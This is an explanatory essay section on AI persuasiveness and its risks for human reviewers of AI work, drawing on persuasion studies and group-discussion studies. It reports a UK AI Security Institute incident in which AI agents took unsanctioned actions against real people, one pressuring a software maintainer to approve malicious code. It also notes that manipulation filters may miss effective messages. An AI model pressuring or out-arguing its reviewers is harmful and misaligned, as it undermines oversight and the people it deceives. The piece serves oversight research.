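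### How persuasive AI is now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat about it. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers.

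The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It typically sent nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

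These results suggest that limiting the length of the case an AI may make to its reviewers would be an easy precaution. When the researchers asked again, typically ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again. That fading is little help to a reviewer who has to sign the same day. However, reviewers can often test a proposal, whereas no test can settle an opinion on policy.

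Answering questions that have right answers is closer to a reviewer's job. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions alone and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. For some people, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 21% of the time when they were told after each conversation whether their final answer was right, and 48% of the time when they were not. Without that feedback, people trusted an adviser that was always right no more than one that was always wrong.

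Most reviewers are closer to the second situation, since they seldom find out which of their approvals were mistakes. Seeding errors into the work they review would give them some of that feedback. The participants in this experiment also committed to their own answers before the conversation, so judging first is not enough to protect someone from an AI that can argue.

In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. If that holds at work, a second reviewer might defer more to an AI that reviewed first than to a human colleague. The Swedish radiologists instead deferred less to AI, dismissing nearly all of the flags that only it raised. One possible reason is that their program could not explain or defend its flags. Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the AI's answer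 did.

Filtering out manipulative language may not help much. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change participants' beliefs and behaviour on health, finance and public policy. But how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so software that counts such tactics could miss the most effective messages. The results also differed by topic and country, which is a reason to test an AI's influence on the people who will review its work.

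### AI in group discussions

All of these experiments paired one person with one AI. The closest studies of groups have more mixed results, some of them encouraging. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose a job candidate, with each member holding some information the others lacked. Without help, 32.6% of the groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 56.5% when an AI that did not know the answer encouraged discussion. An AI can therefore counteract deference by getting people to share what only they know.

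An AI can also influence a group without improving its decision. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they measurably steered the groups, and people still preferred having them. A reviewer's satisfaction with an AI assistant is therefore poor evidence that it has stayed neutral.

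People may also become less wary of AI suggestions when AI agents make up much of their group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes groups in which people and AI agents worked towards shared descriptions over 40 rounds of paired conversation. People were less willing to adopt suggestions from partners they believed were AI, but this reluctance weakened in groups with a high proportion of AI agents.

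None of these studies tests a panel of overseers who have to approve or reject an AI's work, so it is not known how much deference between overseers would help a persuasive AI. A direct test would give pairs of reviewers a mixture of sound and faulty proposals, each with an AI-written argument for approving it, and hide the first reviewer's verdict from half of the second reviewers. If faulty proposals passed much more often when the second reviewer could see the first verdict, deference would be the likely reason.

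### An AI agent that pressured a reviewer

The most direct evidence of deliberate exploitation comes from a test that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge that AI agents using seven models attempted 122 times in July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to pressure the human maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from this or the other incidents.

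AISI found unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of the ten used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not a good estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted belonged to one sustained effort, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

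The conditions also differed from public use of these models, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Some instructions contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in other runs the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor forbidden it. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with a real person and when it believed that everything was part of a fictional test.

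Experts disagree about how significant this is. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do damage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, takes such incidents very seriously because agents from several developers have behaved in similar ways, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the lack of monitoring. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and discovered the problem through its general network security.

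Mitchell's point explains why the agent was attacking software, but not why it turned, without anyone suggesting it, to the person who had to approve the code. The incident therefore shows that an AI agent can treat a human reviewer as an obstacle and try to get past them, at least under these conditions. It does not show that an AI would exploit deference between overseers, because the decision rested with one person.

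The maintainer's refusal is welcome, but it is weak evidence that human review will stop such changes. Even if half of all maintainers would have given in, there was a 50% chance that this one would refuse. AISI itself says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. Agents can also try many times. Suppose one reviewer in 20 would approve such a change, and agents target 20 projects. If each project has a single reviewer, or a second one who signs whatever the first approves, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 64%. If two people at each project review the code separately and their errors are independent, the chance falls to 5%.
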